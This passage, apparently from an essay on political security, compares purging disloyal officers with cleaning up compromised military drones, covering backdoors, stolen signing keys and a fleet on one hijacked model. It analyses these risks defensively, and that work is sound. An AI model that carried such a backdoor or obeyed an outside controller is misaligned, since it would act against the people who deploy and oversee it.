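| Deterrence | Punishment may discourage other recruits | No effect on machines, and none on an attacker nobody can identify |
| Risk that the outsider remains | Undiscovered agents keep their posts | One surviving backdoor or stolen key may give access to the whole fleet |

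A ruler can search for compromised machines much more aggressively than for disloyal officers, because wrongly suspecting a machine does less harm. If the investigation had wrongly suspected 999 drones instead of 999 loyal officers, technicians could have reloaded their software in a few days and returned them all to service in the same condition. An officer who has spent five months in jail may come back less loyal, and his colleagues may avoid any decision that could look suspicious.

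A ruler can remove people a few at a time. Ukraine suspended the head of its security service, the SBU, during a war while most of the agency's officers kept working. If all of a ruler's drones run the same compromised model, however, he must either ground them all and have no defence until the model is repaired, or keep flying machines that may obey someone else. He can avoid this choice if he has kept some drones on an unrelated model, or enough soldiers to manage without drones for a month.

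Punishment is also less useful against attacks on machines. Koziura's life sentence may deter another colonel from accepting a Russian offer, but wiping one drone has no effect on the next, and a hacker abroad may never face trial. The ruler can punish only the people he can reach, who are often his own engineers. If he arrests everyone who had access to the signing key, he may catch the person who sold it, but he will also lose the people who know how to build and sign the repair.
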